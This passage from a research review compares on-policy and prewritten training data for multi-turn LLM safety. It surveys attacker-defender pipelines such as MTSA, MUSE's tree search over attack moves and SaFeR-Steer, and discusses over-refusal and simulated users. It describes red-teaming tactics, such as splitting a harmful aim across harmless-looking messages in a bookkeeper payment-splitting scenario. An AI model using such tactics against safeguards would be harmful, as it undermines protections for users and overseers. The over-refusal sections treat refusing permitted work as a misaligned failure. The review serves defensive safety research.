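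1. Both models start from the same opening messages, so $\Delta_0 = 0$.
2. A history together with its next reply can differ because the history differs or because the models reply differently to the same history. At turn $t$, the total difference is therefore at most $\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$.
3. The user now writes the next message. If the user reacts to the same conversation in the same way whichever model wrote it, this can't increase the difference, so $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$. The history mismatch grows by at most the latest deviation, which gives $\Delta_t \le \varepsilon_0 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$.
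4. No reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, so the expected reward at turn $t$ differs by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$.
5. In the sum over all turns, the deviation at turn $i$ counts once for that turn and once for each later turn, or $H-i$ times.

With $J$ as the expected total reward, the result is

$$|J_{\text{student}} - J_{\text{teacher}}| \le R_{\max}\,\big[H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\varepsilon_1 + \dots + 2\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\big]$$

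If the deviation is 0.02 at every turn, the sum in brackets is $0.02 \times H(H+1)/2$. The most the student can lose is then $1.1\,R_{\max}$ of a possible $10\,R_{\max}$ over 10 turns, and $16.4\,R_{\max}$ of a possible $40\,R_{\max}$ over 40 turns. Making the conversation four times as long raises the limit about fifteenfold.

This is a worst-case bound, which allows for every deviation spoiling all the turns after it. Suppose the teacher never gives an unsafe reply, and the student, when continuing the teacher's histories, behaves identically except that 1% of its replies are unsafe. The deviation is then exactly 0.02, because the 1% of probability that moves is counted both as a loss for safe replies and as a gain for unsafe ones. If the student always returns to the teacher's behavior after a slip, a 40-turn conversation contains 0.4 unsafe replies on average. If every reply after its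 first slip is also unsafe, the average is 7.2. The student's error rate on the teacher's histories is 1% in both cases, so a test on prewritten conversations would give the same result for both.

The theorem also holds for any two models, no matter how they were trained, so it can't show by itself that prewritten histories produce a worse student. It also doesn't show that a student that deviates from the model that wrote the data does worse. It limits the difference in both directions, so the student could also do better, and reinforcement learning is meant to move the student away from that model.

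Arora and colleagues measured the build-up of errors in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They had it continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, up to 512 tokens in all, and compared its predictions with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. When GPT-2 always picked the likeliest token, its total error was 61% higher than it would have been with no build-up (a figure caption gives over 70%). With ordinary random sampling, the excess was 39%. But this was text completion by a model never trained as an assistant, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt exposure bias matters much.

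### Fixed histories against self-generated ones

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* also compares the two kinds of training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on tutoring a student in mathematics and on editing a document with a user. One version trained on recorded histories, while the others held their own conversations of up to seven rounds with a simulated user.

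| Histories in training | Math tutoring (accuracy) | Document editing (BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Recorded | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Self-generated, with an off-the-shelf simulated user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Self-generated, with a specially trained simulated user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

In math, the model did better when it trained on its own conversations than on recorded histories. In editing, it did much worse with the off-the-shelf simulated user, and its lead with the trained simulated user was smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's claim that interactive training "consistently outperforms" training on recorded histories therefore doesn't fit its own table. The paper also doesn't report scores by turn, which would show whether the advantage grows during a conversation, as the theory suggests.

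The best source for scores by turn is an older experiment in *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). In its method, REFUEL, the student converses with a simulated user, then goes back to a random turn and writes two different replies. REFUEL continues both conversations to the end and trains the student on the difference between their final rewards. The closest control, a version of an earlier method called REBEL, does the same but starts from recorded histories. A second matched pair trains only the last reply, with one version using recorded histories and the other using histories the student generated.

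The student was Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original one in 500 test conversations.

| Histories in training | Replies trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Any turn | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| Self-generated (REFUEL) | Any turn | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Recorded | Last only | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
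| Self-generated | Last only | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |

In both pairs, the model that trained on its own histories was worse at turn 1, about equal at turn 2, and better from turn 3 on. This is roughly what exposure bias predicts, since there are no earlier replies at turn 1. Each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single difference.

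Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the user's questions came from existing data sets and didn't depend on the replies. On HH-RLHF, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, and the recorded-history control won 78.6%. On UltraInteract, the reasoning data used in the main experiment, the gap was much wider, at 79.6% to 34.4%. But training only the last reply on recorded histories still reached 70.4% on UltraInteract, so recorded histories can't be the main reason for the control's low win rate.

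Although HH-RLHF includes safety data, GPT-4 judged only which reply was better overall, so these win rates measure how well the models performed as general assistants, not how safe they were.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is reinforcement learning on rollouts in which the student writes all the earlier replies itself, as in the multi-turn safety system SaFeR-Steer. The student then practices on its own mistakes, but it gets little practice on rare ones. A mistake that occurs at turn 3 in 1% of conversations will appear in only about 100 of 10,000 rollouts. The score also measures only how well the student's next reply worked, so the student has to produce a good recovery by chance before training can reinforce it.

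Generating rollouts takes a lot of time because the simulated user or the sandbox has to run throughout training. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that it took 87% to 96% of the time for each training step.

Developers can instead mix a little of the student's own output into prewritten conversations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2022) did this in *UBARv2* for a booking assistant that keeps a running note of what the customer wants. At each turn, they replaced the correct note with the model's own version 1% of the time, on average. The overall score rose from 93.8 to 95.0. Most of the improvement came from another change, which trained the model to give consistent predictions despite random noise inside the network and raised the score to 100.3.

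**Expert correction.** Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student acts, and an expert gives the right action for every point the student reached. The developer adds these corrections to the data, retrains the student, and repeats the process. This can reduce the growth in errors from quadratic to linear, which would cut the unsafe replies in the slip example from 7.2 to 0.4.

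The drawback is that the expert has to label new histories in every round. For language models, the expert is usually a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a reply and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student learns from every token instead of a single score for the whole reply.

Teachers aren't always reliable in this role, because the student's histories are unfamiliar to them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. They compared a teacher's predictions after the student's reasoning with its predictions after its own reasoning, and the two differed more as the text got longer. A careful safety teacher that has never suggested splitting a payment could have the same difficulty, because it has no more practice than the student at withdrawing the suggestion.

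Wang and colleagues' own method comes closest to producing recovery examples. The student reasons through a problem while the teacher checks how plausible each step is. When a step's plausibility falls below a threshold, the program goes back to where plausibility dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a better continuation from the last good point. The program then adds a transition and this continuation after the student's faulty steps, so the example shows an error followed by its correction. Training on such examples improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. "Safe" in their paper means the reasoning is on track, not harmless.

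A safety pipeline could build similar examples by letting the student talk to a simulated hostile user, having a judge find the first unsafe reply, and having a careful model write the next one. In the bookkeeper's conversation, the new reply would withdraw the suggestion from turn 3 and decline to work out the parts. Trainers would mask the unsafe reply so that the student learns only the correction. They would also need to keep many ordinary conversations in the training data, or the student might start retracting replies that were fine.

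The hard part is finding the turn where the conversation went wrong. The examples also go out of date as the student changes and makes different mistakes. Recovery can't undo everything. Once the payment agent has sent the $40,000, the best it can do is tell the user at once.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) make each agent rollout at least four times as fast in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. Their method gives the student the beginning of a recorded teacher trajectory, including the tool results, and the student writes only the next step. The teacher then grades that step token by token. No tool has to run during training.

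They tested it on competition math with a Python tool and on questions that require a search engine. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 53.7 in math with replayed prefixes and 51.0 with full rollouts. In search, it scored 39.0 and 39.1. So the student did just as well when the teacher had written all the earlier steps, as long as the student wrote the current one. Liao and colleagues think replay scored higher in math because full rollouts gave the teacher histories on which its advice was poor. In line with this, prefixes from a larger or stronger model than the teacher made the student worse.

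Replay has two drawbacks for safety. The history contains only the teacher's steps, so the student never has to continue from its own mistakes. Replay also favors early steps, because each step is 0.6 times as likely to enter training as the one before. In the thirty-step payment run, the first three steps would make up 78% of the samples, while step 19, where the agent opens the suspicious email, would appear in about one sample in 25,000. A developer could change the weighting, but it was part of why the method worked in math.

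### When prewritten data is good enough

Xie and colleagues (October 2026) provide the strongest evidence that a model's training conversations don't need to contain earlier replies it wrote itself. They took four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train copies of each into specialists, for example in math or in finding and buying products on a simulated store website. They then tried to combine the specialists' skills in a single student that started from the same original model.

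Plain SFT on the specialists' recorded work did about as well as on-policy distillation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT recovered 98.2% of the specialists' gains on a mixed set of tasks and 99.0% on a set of only multi-step agent tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. Distillation used 14.8 times as much computing time as SFT on the mixed set and 23.1 times as much on the agent tasks, not counting the one-time generation of the specialists' data.

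The researchers then repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had won, this time tuning both methods.

| Task | Published: prewritten data | Published: on-policy | Repeated: prewritten data | Repeated: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, code and following instructions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| Grade-school math | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| Household tasks in a text-based world | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
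| Competition math with a Python tool | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

In the last row, a comparison from Liao and colleagues' paper, a gap of six points shrank to almost nothing. On-policy training was still slightly ahead in all four comparisons, but most of its published advantage came from testing it against weak versions of the alternative. In three of the four, Xie and colleagues tuned the training on the same benchmarks they report, which may have raised the scores in the repeated comparisons somewhat.

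A theoretical result helps explain why prewritten data can work so well. Let $L$ be the student's extra loss, compared with the teacher's own, added up over a whole teacher trajectory. Then the student's success rate can't differ from the teacher's by more than

$$\sqrt{L/2}$$

The student that slips in 1% of its replies has an $L$ of 0.40 over 40 turns, which allows a difference of up to 45 percentage points. Its actual chance of slipping at least once is 33%. Errors can therefore still build up, but a student that copies its teacher closely enough rarely reaches an unfamiliar history. A very close copy is possible when both started from the same model, because the teacher is then the same network with different weights.

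Prewritten data did this well only when Xie and colleagues kept just the specialists' successful attempts and found the right learning rate. Without the filter, SFT recovered 6.5 to 7 points less of the gains, while on-policy training lost at most 1.6. The learning rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points.

The shared starting point mattered too. When an 8-billion-parameter model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student the agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.3% of the teacher's gains and on-policy distillation only 73.3%. But SFT lowered the student's scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. Many alignment pipelines also use a large model, such as GPT-4o, to write the replies for a smaller one. If the student loses some of its earlier safety training as well, prewritten data could do harm that a test of the new skill wouldn't reveal.

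None of these comparisons included a user who wanted the student to fail. Both theoretical results rely on averages over the teacher's conversations, so a student can score well even if it handles a few rare histories badly. Those histories stay rare in ordinary tasks, but a hostile user can look for them and try again after every refusal. Practice on the student's own mistakes is therefore more valuable for safety than the results on task skill suggest. We can't know how much more valuable without an experiment that tests both kinds of training against the same attackers and counts unsafe replies after the first mistake.

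## How are multi-turn safety conversations generated, and what does training on them achieve?

Training on generated conversations makes small and medium-sized models much harder to lead into harmful replies. Attack success rates fell by roughly 40% to 90% on attacks and tests from outside the training pipeline. It's less clear how elaborate the conversations need to be, because fixed scripts account for much of the gain and some single-turn training comes close to matching multi-turn training. The studies also contain little evidence about over-refusal in conversations.

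The generation methods differ mainly in how much the simulated user reacts to the model. They range from methods where the user never sees a reply to methods where a second model reads each reply during training and writes the next message to exploit its weaknesses.

### Conversations that don't react to the model

Graf and colleagues use the simplest method. They take a request from an existing data set and have GPT-4.1 write other user messages based on that request alone. Some are paraphrases, as if the user disliked the first answer, and others are related questions. The pipeline puts one to seven of these messages before the original request, and a model fills in the replies. Because no message depends on a reply, the pipeline doesn't need to simulate a user.

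In the bookkeeper's case, this method could produce several versions of the question about splitting payments. These would imitate a user who keeps asking, but not one who builds on something the assistant inadvertently revealed.

The study trained Olmo 3 7B as the student and measured its chat quality, not its safety. In the self-comparison test, a judge compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to the final request alone. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the conversational reply, so a score below 50% means the model does worse in conversation.

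| Training | Self-comparison | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| More SFT, on 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference training without multi-turn data | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference training with 10,000 stacked conversations added | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |

SFT produced the larger gain but lowered the score on each single-turn test by about five points. Preference training produced half the gain and barely changed the other scores. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more on the quality of the model that wrote the replies.

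Most of the SFT gain remained when the researchers cut every added conversation to a single turn. They tested this on a mix of stacked conversations and self-talk, in which a model also plays the user. The self-comparison score rose from 30.1 to 40.2 with single turns and to 41.9 with the full conversations. The single-turn version lowered IFEval and MMLU scores too, so the multi-turn format wasn't the cause of those losses. The extra turns mattered more in a comparison with a strong model's answers, where the score rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with one turn and to 20.7 with all of them.

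Scripting all the user's questions before writing the replies, as Chen and colleagues do, can make the questions follow from one another. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.32 for consistency after training on their data, and 7.10 after training on the best of four older conversation sets.

Writing the questions first has a drawback for safety data. The generator has the bookkeeper's eighth message in its context while it writes the first reply, so it may make the assistant wary before there is any reason for suspicion. A deployed model doesn't have the user's later messages when it replies.

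### Attackers that read the replies

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other. The attacker is first fine-tuned on 100 varied dialogues in which an attacker assesses the conversation before each message. In each of the three training rounds that follow, the attacker pursues harmful aims drawn from a sample of 600, in conversations of up to five turns. The training also includes harmless prompts from a sample of 1,000. Both models then learn from the results, so each new round starts with a better attacker and a safer defender.

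The defender's training method comes from REFUEL, which compares how a conversation ends after each of two replies, $r$ and $r'$, to the same history $s$. Here a reward model scores the two endings as $R$ and $R'$ for safety and helpfulness, and training minimizes

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right)-(R-R')\right]^2$$

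The first part measures how far the model has shifted its preference from $r'$ to $r$, and $\eta$ sets how large that shift should be. The loss is zero when the shift matches the difference between the endings' scores. A reply at turn six that tells the bookkeeper how to stay under the limit may look mild. But if the conversation then ends in a full payment schedule, the low final score counts against that reply.

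Continuing every conversation to the end takes more computation. By the paper's token counts, the total is 20% higher than for training on the last turn alone. (The paper reports 17%, but it divides by the new total instead of the old one.)

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* divides the attacker's work between two models. A planner sets a strategy for each turn, and an attacker writes the messages and can generate images to go with them. A third model replies. The pipeline keeps a dialogue only if several judge models all approve it. The resulting data set, MINT-Safe, averages four turns per dialogue. The attacker's messages respond to the third model's replies, but they are fixed once the data set is finished, so the tactics can't change when the model being trained learns to refuse.

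Attacker models may also run out of effective attacks as a conversation continues. The toxicity score of replies to Guo and colleagues' attacker peaked at 3.49 at turn 3 and fell to 2.15 by turn 8. Data from such attackers may therefore contain few skillful long attacks.

### Searching for the turn that matters

In the tree search of *MUSE*, the attacker chooses one of several kinds of move at each turn, such as broadening the topic or dividing the harmful aim into smaller questions. The program then asks the original harmful question to check whether the model would now answer it. To decide which move to try next, it picks the one with the highest value of

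$$\frac{Q}{N}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $Q$ is the number of those tries that ended in a successful attack, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of times the search has visited the point where the move begins. The first term favors moves that have worked, and the second favors moves the search has rarely tried.

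After the search, $Q/N$ is the turn's risk score. Suppose 12 of 20 continuations of the bookkeeper's conversation from turn six produce the payment schedule, but only 2 of 20 from turn one do. The scores are 0.6 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would select only turn six for training. The paper gives its threshold as 5, but a share of successes can't exceed 1, so the real value is unclear. Because the search keeps returning to moves that work, the score reflects the risk from a determined attacker rather than an ordinary user.

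Training on these risky turns as well as on the successful attacks worked better than standard DPO. All the training conversations came from attacks on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded. ActorAttack is another team's method.

| Model | Attack | Before training | Standard DPO | With risky turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE's own | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
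| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE's own | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B also became safer, but MUSE's own attack still succeeded nearly half the time. Conversations that expose one model's weaknesses don't fully prepare another.

### An attacker inside the training loop

*SaFeR-Steer*, published in April 2026, combines scripted conversations with an attacker that adapts during training. The process has five steps:

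1. A generator turns single questions about images into the user's side of a conversation, with up to ten messages. There are three kinds of these seeds. Benign seeds have no harmful aim, obfuscated-risk seeds spread one over messages that look harmless, and strong red-team seeds use a known attack strategy. The pipeline keeps a strong seed only if it succeeds against a fixed target model.
2. GPT-5.2 scores the candidates, of which there are about 105,000 for training, and fixed rules filter them.
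3. For the SFT data, one model rewrites each user message to fit the conversation so far, and another answers under safety guidelines. A dialogue survives only if its least safe reply and its average helpfulness both reach a threshold. This leaves 12,934 dialogues with an average of 6.2 turns.
4. The student trains on the replies in these dialogues.
5. Reinforcement learning starts from 2,000 other dialogues in which the risk depends on the history. The student writes each reply. A tutor model scores it for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then adapts the next user message to what the student just said.

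If the student reveals a way around the approval limit, the tutor can follow up on it in the next message, whereas a fixed script would continue with its next question.

The researchers also had three people judge whether sampled dialogues could plausibly be real conversations. All three agreed on 91% of the SFT dialogues. That figure includes any dialogues they all found implausible, so it doesn't show how many they judged plausible.

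### Scoring a whole conversation

A conversation with one dangerous reply can still have a good average. *SaFeR-Steer* therefore mixes the average with the worst turn. The tutor's three scores for each reply become a single number $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and a conversation of $T$ turns receives the reward

$$R=\lambda\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Their average is 0.725. If the worst turn and the average have equal weight ($\lambda=0.5$), the reward is

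$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.725=0.4625$$

A conversation that scored 0.725 at every turn would have the same average but keep the full reward of 0.725.

The student produces five rollouts for each starting dialogue, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If the other four rollouts score 0.9 at every turn, the one with the bad reply falls 0.14 below the group's average when the reward is only the average score across turns. With the mixed reward, it falls 0.35 below, so the penalty is two and a half times as large.

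This penalty applies to every reply in the rollout, including the three good ones, whereas MUSE and Guo et al. compare two replies at one turn. Another weakness is that the program combines the three scores before finding the worst turn, so a high usefulness score can partly hide an unsafe reply.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* gives more weight to turns where the model is inconsistent. Its training method, TAD-Align, first teaches refusal with 500 examples, then uses reinforcement learning on 7,000 dialogues from MINT-Safe. The student produces eight rollouts for each dialogue. With $v_t$ as the variance of their safety scores at turn $t$ and $\bar r_t$ as the average, the turn's weight in the reward grows with

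$$U_t=v_t\,e^{-\bar r_t}$$

If some rollouts refuse at turn six and others help, the variance is high and turn six gets more weight. But if every rollout is equally unsafe at a turn, the variance is zero and so is $U_t$, just as for a turn that is always safe. The paper says the exponential term handles this case, but multiplying it by zero removes its effect.

The same paper compares this weighting with two simpler ones on SafeMT, a test of multi-turn safety with images. A judge also compared each trained model's helpfulness with that of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

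| Weighting of turns | Attack success rate | Wins against the original for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9% | 50% |
| All turns equal | 29.5% | 27% |
| Worst turn | 10.4% | 52% |
| Inconsistent turns (TAD-Align) | 28.1% | 63% |

The researchers prefer their own weighting for its balance, and the judge also rated its replies slightly better for harmlessness. But the worst-turn version looks better for a developer worried mainly about attacks, because it let through about a third as many as TAD-Align and was still as helpful as the original model.

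### Results of the five methods

Where possible, the table uses a test or attack that the method's own pipeline didn't generate. The tests and judges differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Training data | Turns | Base model | Safety gain | Effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 10,000 conversations | 2–8 | Olmo 3 7B | Not measured | Self-comparison 30.1 → 42.9 after SFT, with losses on IFEval and MMLU |
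| Guo and colleagues | 3 rounds, each with 600 harmful aims and 1,000 harmless prompts | Up to 5 | Zephyr-7B | ActorAttack success 43.5% → 12.5% | MT-Bench (chat quality) 6.76 → 6.78 |
| *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* | 7,000 dialogues and 500 refusal examples | 4 on average | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SafeMT attack success 48.9% → 28.1% | Wins 63% of comparisons with the original |
| *MUSE* | Preference pairs from attacks on Llama-3-8B | Up to 5 | Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack success 14% → 1% | MT-Bench 7.14 → 6.71 |
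| *SaFeR-Steer* | 12,934 dialogues for SFT, 2,000 for reinforcement learning | 1–10 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SafeMT attack success at 8 turns 33.5% → 20.8% | SafeMT helpfulness 18.5 → 43.9 |

In *SaFeR-Steer*, the student's own replies and the adaptive attacker both helped, but less than the fixed conversations did. On the paper's main multi-turn test, SFT on the fixed conversations alone raised the 3-billion-parameter model's safety score from 12.6 to 41.6. Adding reinforcement learning without the adaptive attacker raised it to 51.1, and the full method, which includes the attacker, reached 55.5. Removing the worst-turn reward from the full method lowered the score by 4.5 points. Without the SFT stage, reinforcement learning reached only 24.5, perhaps because an untrained student produces too few good replies to reinforce.

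The base models are also fairly old. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer one, gained 14 points from the full method, compared with 40 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Does single-turn training collapse in conversation?

*SaFeR-Steer* reports that single-turn safety training "collapses" in conversation. The table shows safety scores for the original models, three methods that train on single turns (TIS, SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM), and two versions of the paper's own training.

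| Training | 3B, single-turn test | 3B, multi-turn test | 7B, single-turn test | 7B, multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS | 73.2 | 26.9 | 82.5 | 36.7 |
| SPA-VL | 73.5 | 23.8 | 77.1 | 37.3 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.0 | 32.4 | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| Multi-turn SFT | 79.9 | 41.6 | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 81.8 | 55.6 | 87.9 | 64.9 |

The scores of about 73 and about 27 are not directly comparable because the two tests have different passing rules. A single reply passes if it gets the top safety score of 3, while a conversation passes if its replies average at least 2.8. The standard is strict, since a correct refusal that lectures the user gets only a 2.

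A model could therefore score much lower on conversations without becoming less safe during them. Suppose each reply has a 73% chance of scoring 3, whatever came before, and the conversation has six turns. If every miss costs exactly one point, the conversation can afford one miss. If every miss costs more, it can't afford any. The pass rates would be

$$0.73^6+6\times0.27\times0.73^5\approx49\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.73^6\approx15\%$$

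The measured scores of 24 to 32 for the 3-billion-parameter models fall within this range. Real turns aren't equally hard or independent, and the test conversations begin harmlessly, so the calculation doesn't rule out a real decline. But the gap between the two columns doesn't measure the size of any such decline.

Comparisons within the multi-turn test are more informative. As a control, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on single-turn data. It scored 21.8 after SFT and 17.1 after further reinforcement learning, while the multi-turn versions scored 41.6 and 55.5. Multi-turn data clearly helped on this test, but the format of the data isn't the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter SaFeR-VLM, trained on single turns, scored five points higher than the multi-turn SFT model.

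Single-turn training compares better on other tests. Guo and colleagues compared their method with MART, which also trains an attacker and a defender in rounds but uses single-turn attacks. On CoSafe, an outside multi-turn test where lower scores are safer, MART reduced Zephyr-7B's score from 41.2 to 26.8 and the multi-turn method reduced it to 18.8, so single-turn training achieved almost two-thirds of the improvement. On SafeMT, SPA-VL cut the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9% to 30.9%, close to TAD-Align's 28.1%. But the SPA-VL model won only 33% of helpfulness comparisons with the original model, while the TAD-Align model won 63%. In that study, the main advantage of multi-turn training was that the model stayed helpful.

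*TRACE*, which trains on single turns only, relies on the same kind of transfer.

### Tests from the same pipeline as the training data

A model can do well on a test because it has learned the patterns of the generator that wrote both the test and the training data. This is a serious concern for *SaFeR-Steer*, whose main multi-turn test comes from the same pipeline as its training set. Four of the test's five parts are existing single-turn benchmarks that the pipeline expanded into conversations. The training and test seeds are separate, but the users in both sets of conversations may still sound alike.

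The gains carry over to SafeMT, which a different team built, but they shrink as conversations get longer. The figures are for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Turns in the conversation | Attack success before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The original model was most vulnerable at four turns, while the trained model became more vulnerable with every increase in conversation length. Most of the training conversations had at least five turns, so a lack of long examples doesn't easily explain this. The trained model may have learned to recognize the pipeline's style of long attack better than long attacks in general.

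SafeMT is a less independent test of TAD-Align, because the two papers share a lead author.

Guo and colleagues' training protected Zephyr-7B about as well against outside attacks as against the attacker it trained with. The success rate fell by 68% for their own final attacker and, among the outside attacks, by 71% for ActorAttack and 66% for RedQueen. They call the outside attacks out-of-domain, but the model may have seen similar tactics in training, even though the test conversations were new to it. Their attacker's tactics come from four categories of existing attacks, and the paper cites both ActorAttack and RedQueen when it introduces those categories.

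### Did the models simply refuse more?

A model that refuses everything would score as perfectly safe on most of these measures, so each gain in safety needs a matching test on harmless requests. The helpfulness scores in *SaFeR-Steer* don't provide that test, because they come from safety tests and the judge is instructed not to mark down a correct refusal. The large rise in helpfulness could therefore mean that the model refuses harmful requests more gracefully, not that it answers harmless ones. The benign seeds in the training data should limit over-refusal, but the paper doesn't report a separate test for over-refusal.

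The general-ability tests in *MUSE* cover subjects such as math and science, where a model has little reason to refuse. Scores stayed about the same after training, which shows that training didn't damage the model's general abilities, but these tests barely measure how it handles borderline requests.

Guo and colleagues tested for over-refusal, but their results conflict. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, their table shows Zephyr-7B's score improving from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better), but they write in the text that over-refusal rose by 5.62%.

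*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* has the clearest favorable result. After TAD-Align training, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's over-refusal rate fell from 8.5% to 7.5% on one test and from 17.0% to 12.8% on another. Training the same model on SPA-VL's single-turn data raised the rates to 17.5% and 27.0%. The paper doesn't give these figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

These over-refusal tests use single prompts, but multi-turn safety training teaches a model to treat patterns across messages as suspicious. The model may then also refuse people with a good reason to ask. An auditor might ask how approval limits work, what happens to payments just under the limit, and how someone could split $40,000 to avoid review, in order to write a rule that catches such splitting. That conversation closely resembles the bookkeeper's. To measure over-refusal properly, a developer would need to score the model on pairs of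 conversations like these, with nearly the same messages but different purposes.

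## How realistic are simulated users?

Simulated users are more polite than real ones, reveal more at once, and usually make the assistant's job easier. Two studies found this by having people and language models play the same customers. Neither study included a hostile or suicidal user, so there is much less evidence about the users who matter most for safety data.

### What a simulator knows

A prompted user simulator normally has more information than the assistant. The one in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* receives a description of the task, the complete request or the reference answer, and the conversation so far. It is prompted to act like a person who makes little effort, starts with vague demands and sometimes makes mistakes. It ends the conversation with a fixed signal when it judges that its request has been met or that the assistant can't help.

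A simulator playing the bookkeeper would start the conversation with the aim of moving $40,000 without the owner's approval. It would have to avoid revealing this for several turns, even though it was trained as an assistant to be clear and complete.

The alternative is to train a model on what real users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with 384,336 English conversations from WildChat:

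1. GPT-4o summarized each user's goal in general terms, without the details.
2. A pretrained Llama model learned to write the user's messages, given this summary and the conversation so far.
3. The model also learned to produce a special marker at the point where the real user had stopped.

Developers need to give the simulator a summary of the user's goal to steer it toward a task, but the summary has to be vague because the simulator just repeats a fully detailed one.

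### Why assistants play users badly

Naous and colleagues compared their model, UserLM-8b, with GPT-4o prompted to act as a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o answered its own question 61% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o dropped its original question 29% of the time.

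| Measure (0–100) | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the goal (lower is better) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeps to its original request | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Stops when the real user stopped (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

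More capable assistants weren't reliably better at simulating users, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures. UserLM fit real users' messages better when its training started from a pretrained model instead of an assistant. Both results suggest that assistant training makes models worse at simulating users.

The choice of simulator also changed the assistant's scores. GPT-4o, now as the assistant, scored 74.6% on math and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people did these tasks. UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the necessary information and often added demands that weren't in the task, so some of the drop may come from poor explanations of the task.

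### Comparisons with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

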